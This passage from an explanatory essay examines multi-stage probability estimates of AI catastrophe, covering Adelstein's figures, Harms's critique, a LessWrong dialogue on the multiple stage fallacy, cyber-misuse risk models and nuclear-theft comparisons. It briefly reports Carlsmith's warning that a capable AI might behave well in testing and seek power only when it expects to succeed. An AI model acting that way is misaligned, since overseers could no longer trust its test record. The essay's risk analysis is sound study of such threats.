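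He can keep the second 70 percent if he thinks the better methods make up for the harder problem. That is possible, but it is a further claim, and calling the estimate "conditional" is not evidence for it.

Harms particularly objects to Adelstein's advice to take an outside view of each step, estimating it from broad experience rather than the details of the case. Harms imagines someone who gives humanity a 99 percent chance of surviving advanced AI in each of the next hundred years, because 99 percent sounds reasonable for a distant year like 2093. That general impression would be harmless if used once, but using it a hundred times produces a 63 percent chance of extinction.

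Adelstein's five numbers come close to what Soares's rule predicts. A 50 percent chance at every stage would give a total of 3.1 percent, and the average chance of disaster continuing past each of his stages is 48 percent. The match is suspicious but proves nothing, because his individual figures range from 30 to 90 percent and he argued for each of them.

Harms adds routes to catastrophe that the five stages leave out. One AI might threaten everyone with a weapon even if nearly all the others were safe, humans might gradually lose influence without any takeover, or people might use an obedient AI to do terrible harm. Adelstein had considered that last possibility separately and gave it about 8 percent, three times the 2.6 percent he gave the risk in the book. People who argue about whether 2.6 percent is too low can therefore miss most of the danger he sees.

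Adelstein's first stage gives a 10 percent chance that nobody ever builds such an AI, which includes the chance of a worldwide ban, the outcome the book's authors want. Harms objects that the possibility of stopping should not count as a reason to worry less. The objection is fair if the number is meant to help decide whether to stop, because that decision depends on the risk if people go ahead. By Adelstein's figures that risk is 2.9 percent, so leaving out the first stage hardly changes his result.

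### Pessimists accused of the same error

In *Generalization and the Multiple Stage Fallacy*, a dialogue on the forum LessWrong, a pessimist called Doomimir argues that perhaps two dozen things will change as AI systems go from being too weak to kill everyone to being strong enough. Even if researchers foresee most of the changes, he says, not all of their solutions will work on the first try. A more hopeful character, Simplicia, asks whether he is committing the multiple stage fallacy, which he has mocked in others.

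She points out that multiplying 24 parts at 95 percent each gives only 29 percent, even if the outcome's true probability is 90 percent. She compares this with arguing that AI could never make attractive pictures because it would have to learn hands, birds, composition and colour separately. Image generators can make such pictures because what a system learns about one of these helps with the others.

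Doomimir answers only that the question is stupid, and the dialogue ends. He could have said that early image generators drew hands badly for years and that developers had many chances to correct them. His argument is about a case in which the first serious failure is fatal. This strengthens his view that every part has to work, but it doesn't show that the parts are independent, and the size of his number depends on their independence.

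One reply to the dialogue suggests how to condition on earlier successes and failures. A team is less likely to prevent a fourth problem if it noticed the first three only after they occurred, but there is some reason for hope if it prevented all three. A forecaster can observe the team's record while the stakes are still low and use it to replace some of the 24 guesses.

### Step models of AI misuse

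Other step models concern people who use AI to do harm. The most detailed cover cyberattacks and resemble Bunn's model more than Carlsmith's. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), Steve Barrett, Malcolm Murray and colleagues built nine models of different kinds of attack. They divided each attack into steps from a public catalogue of hackers' techniques, then estimated how AI changes the number of attackers, how often they attack, how likely they are to succeed and how much harm they do.

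Experts, and language models playing the part of experts, based these estimates on AI systems' scores on tests of hacking skill. A computer combined the estimates by drawing many random values from their ranges. Because the same test scores inform several parts of a risk model, an improvement in AI can raise the estimates for all of those parts together. This accounts for the AI's ability as a common factor, but not for the attackers' ability, which is another.

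The second factor can change the conclusion. Suppose an attack has five independent steps, each with a 50 percent chance of success. An AI that raises each chance to 60 percent would raise the chance of completing all five from 3.1 to 7.8 percent, making success about two and a half times as likely.

Now suppose the 50 percent is an average of two equally large groups, skilled attackers with a 90 percent chance at each step and unskilled ones with a 10 percent chance. The AI raises the unskilled attackers' chance to 30 percent but doesn't help the skilled ones, so the average again rises to 60 percent. But the overall chance of success barely rises, from 29.5 to 29.6 percent, because an unskilled attacker still almost never completes all five steps. A test that measures help with one step at a time would greatly overstate the danger here, though it would understate the danger if the AI helped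 the same person through every step.

Analysts of cyberattacks can check some of this, because attacks are common and investigators often find out how far each one got.

### How far the nuclear comparison goes

Carlsmith's later premises share the main weakness of the nuclear models, since nobody has observed how often they come true once the earlier ones have. In both cases, the opponent may also adapt. Carlsmith warns that a capable system might behave well during testing and seek power only when it expects to succeed, much as a terrorist group might wait until the guards had gone. A record of passed tests could then be misleading.

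His warning accidents resemble the alarm after a nuclear theft. If they come early, people may respond and make every later premise less likely. If they never come, or people fix only the visible symptom, the later premises tend to come true together. A tree with a separate branch for a serious warning would represent this better than a single probability of 40 percent for the fifth premise.

Mueller's steps differ in kind from Carlsmith's. Mueller lists barriers facing a small group that wants a bomb, and governments spend money to raise them. Carlsmith's first two premises describe goals that large companies are pursuing with investors' money, so odds low enough to be plausible for a secret plot would be too low for these premises.

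Bunn estimates the chance that one attempt succeeds and then allows for the number of attempts, whereas Carlsmith's fourth premise already covers every developer and system until 2070 and is true if any of them causes enormous damage. If fifty developers each had an independent 2 percent chance of causing it, the chance that at least one did would be 64 percent. If they all used the same methods, so their systems were all safe or all dangerous, it could be as low as 2 percent. Someone who estimates that premise by picturing one careful company may give far too low a number.

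Finally, two groups are known to have sought a nuclear bomb, so twenty years without an explosion could count at least a little against Bunn's estimate. But years without an AI catastrophe provide almost no evidence about Carlsmith's last three premises until systems capable of causing one are in use.
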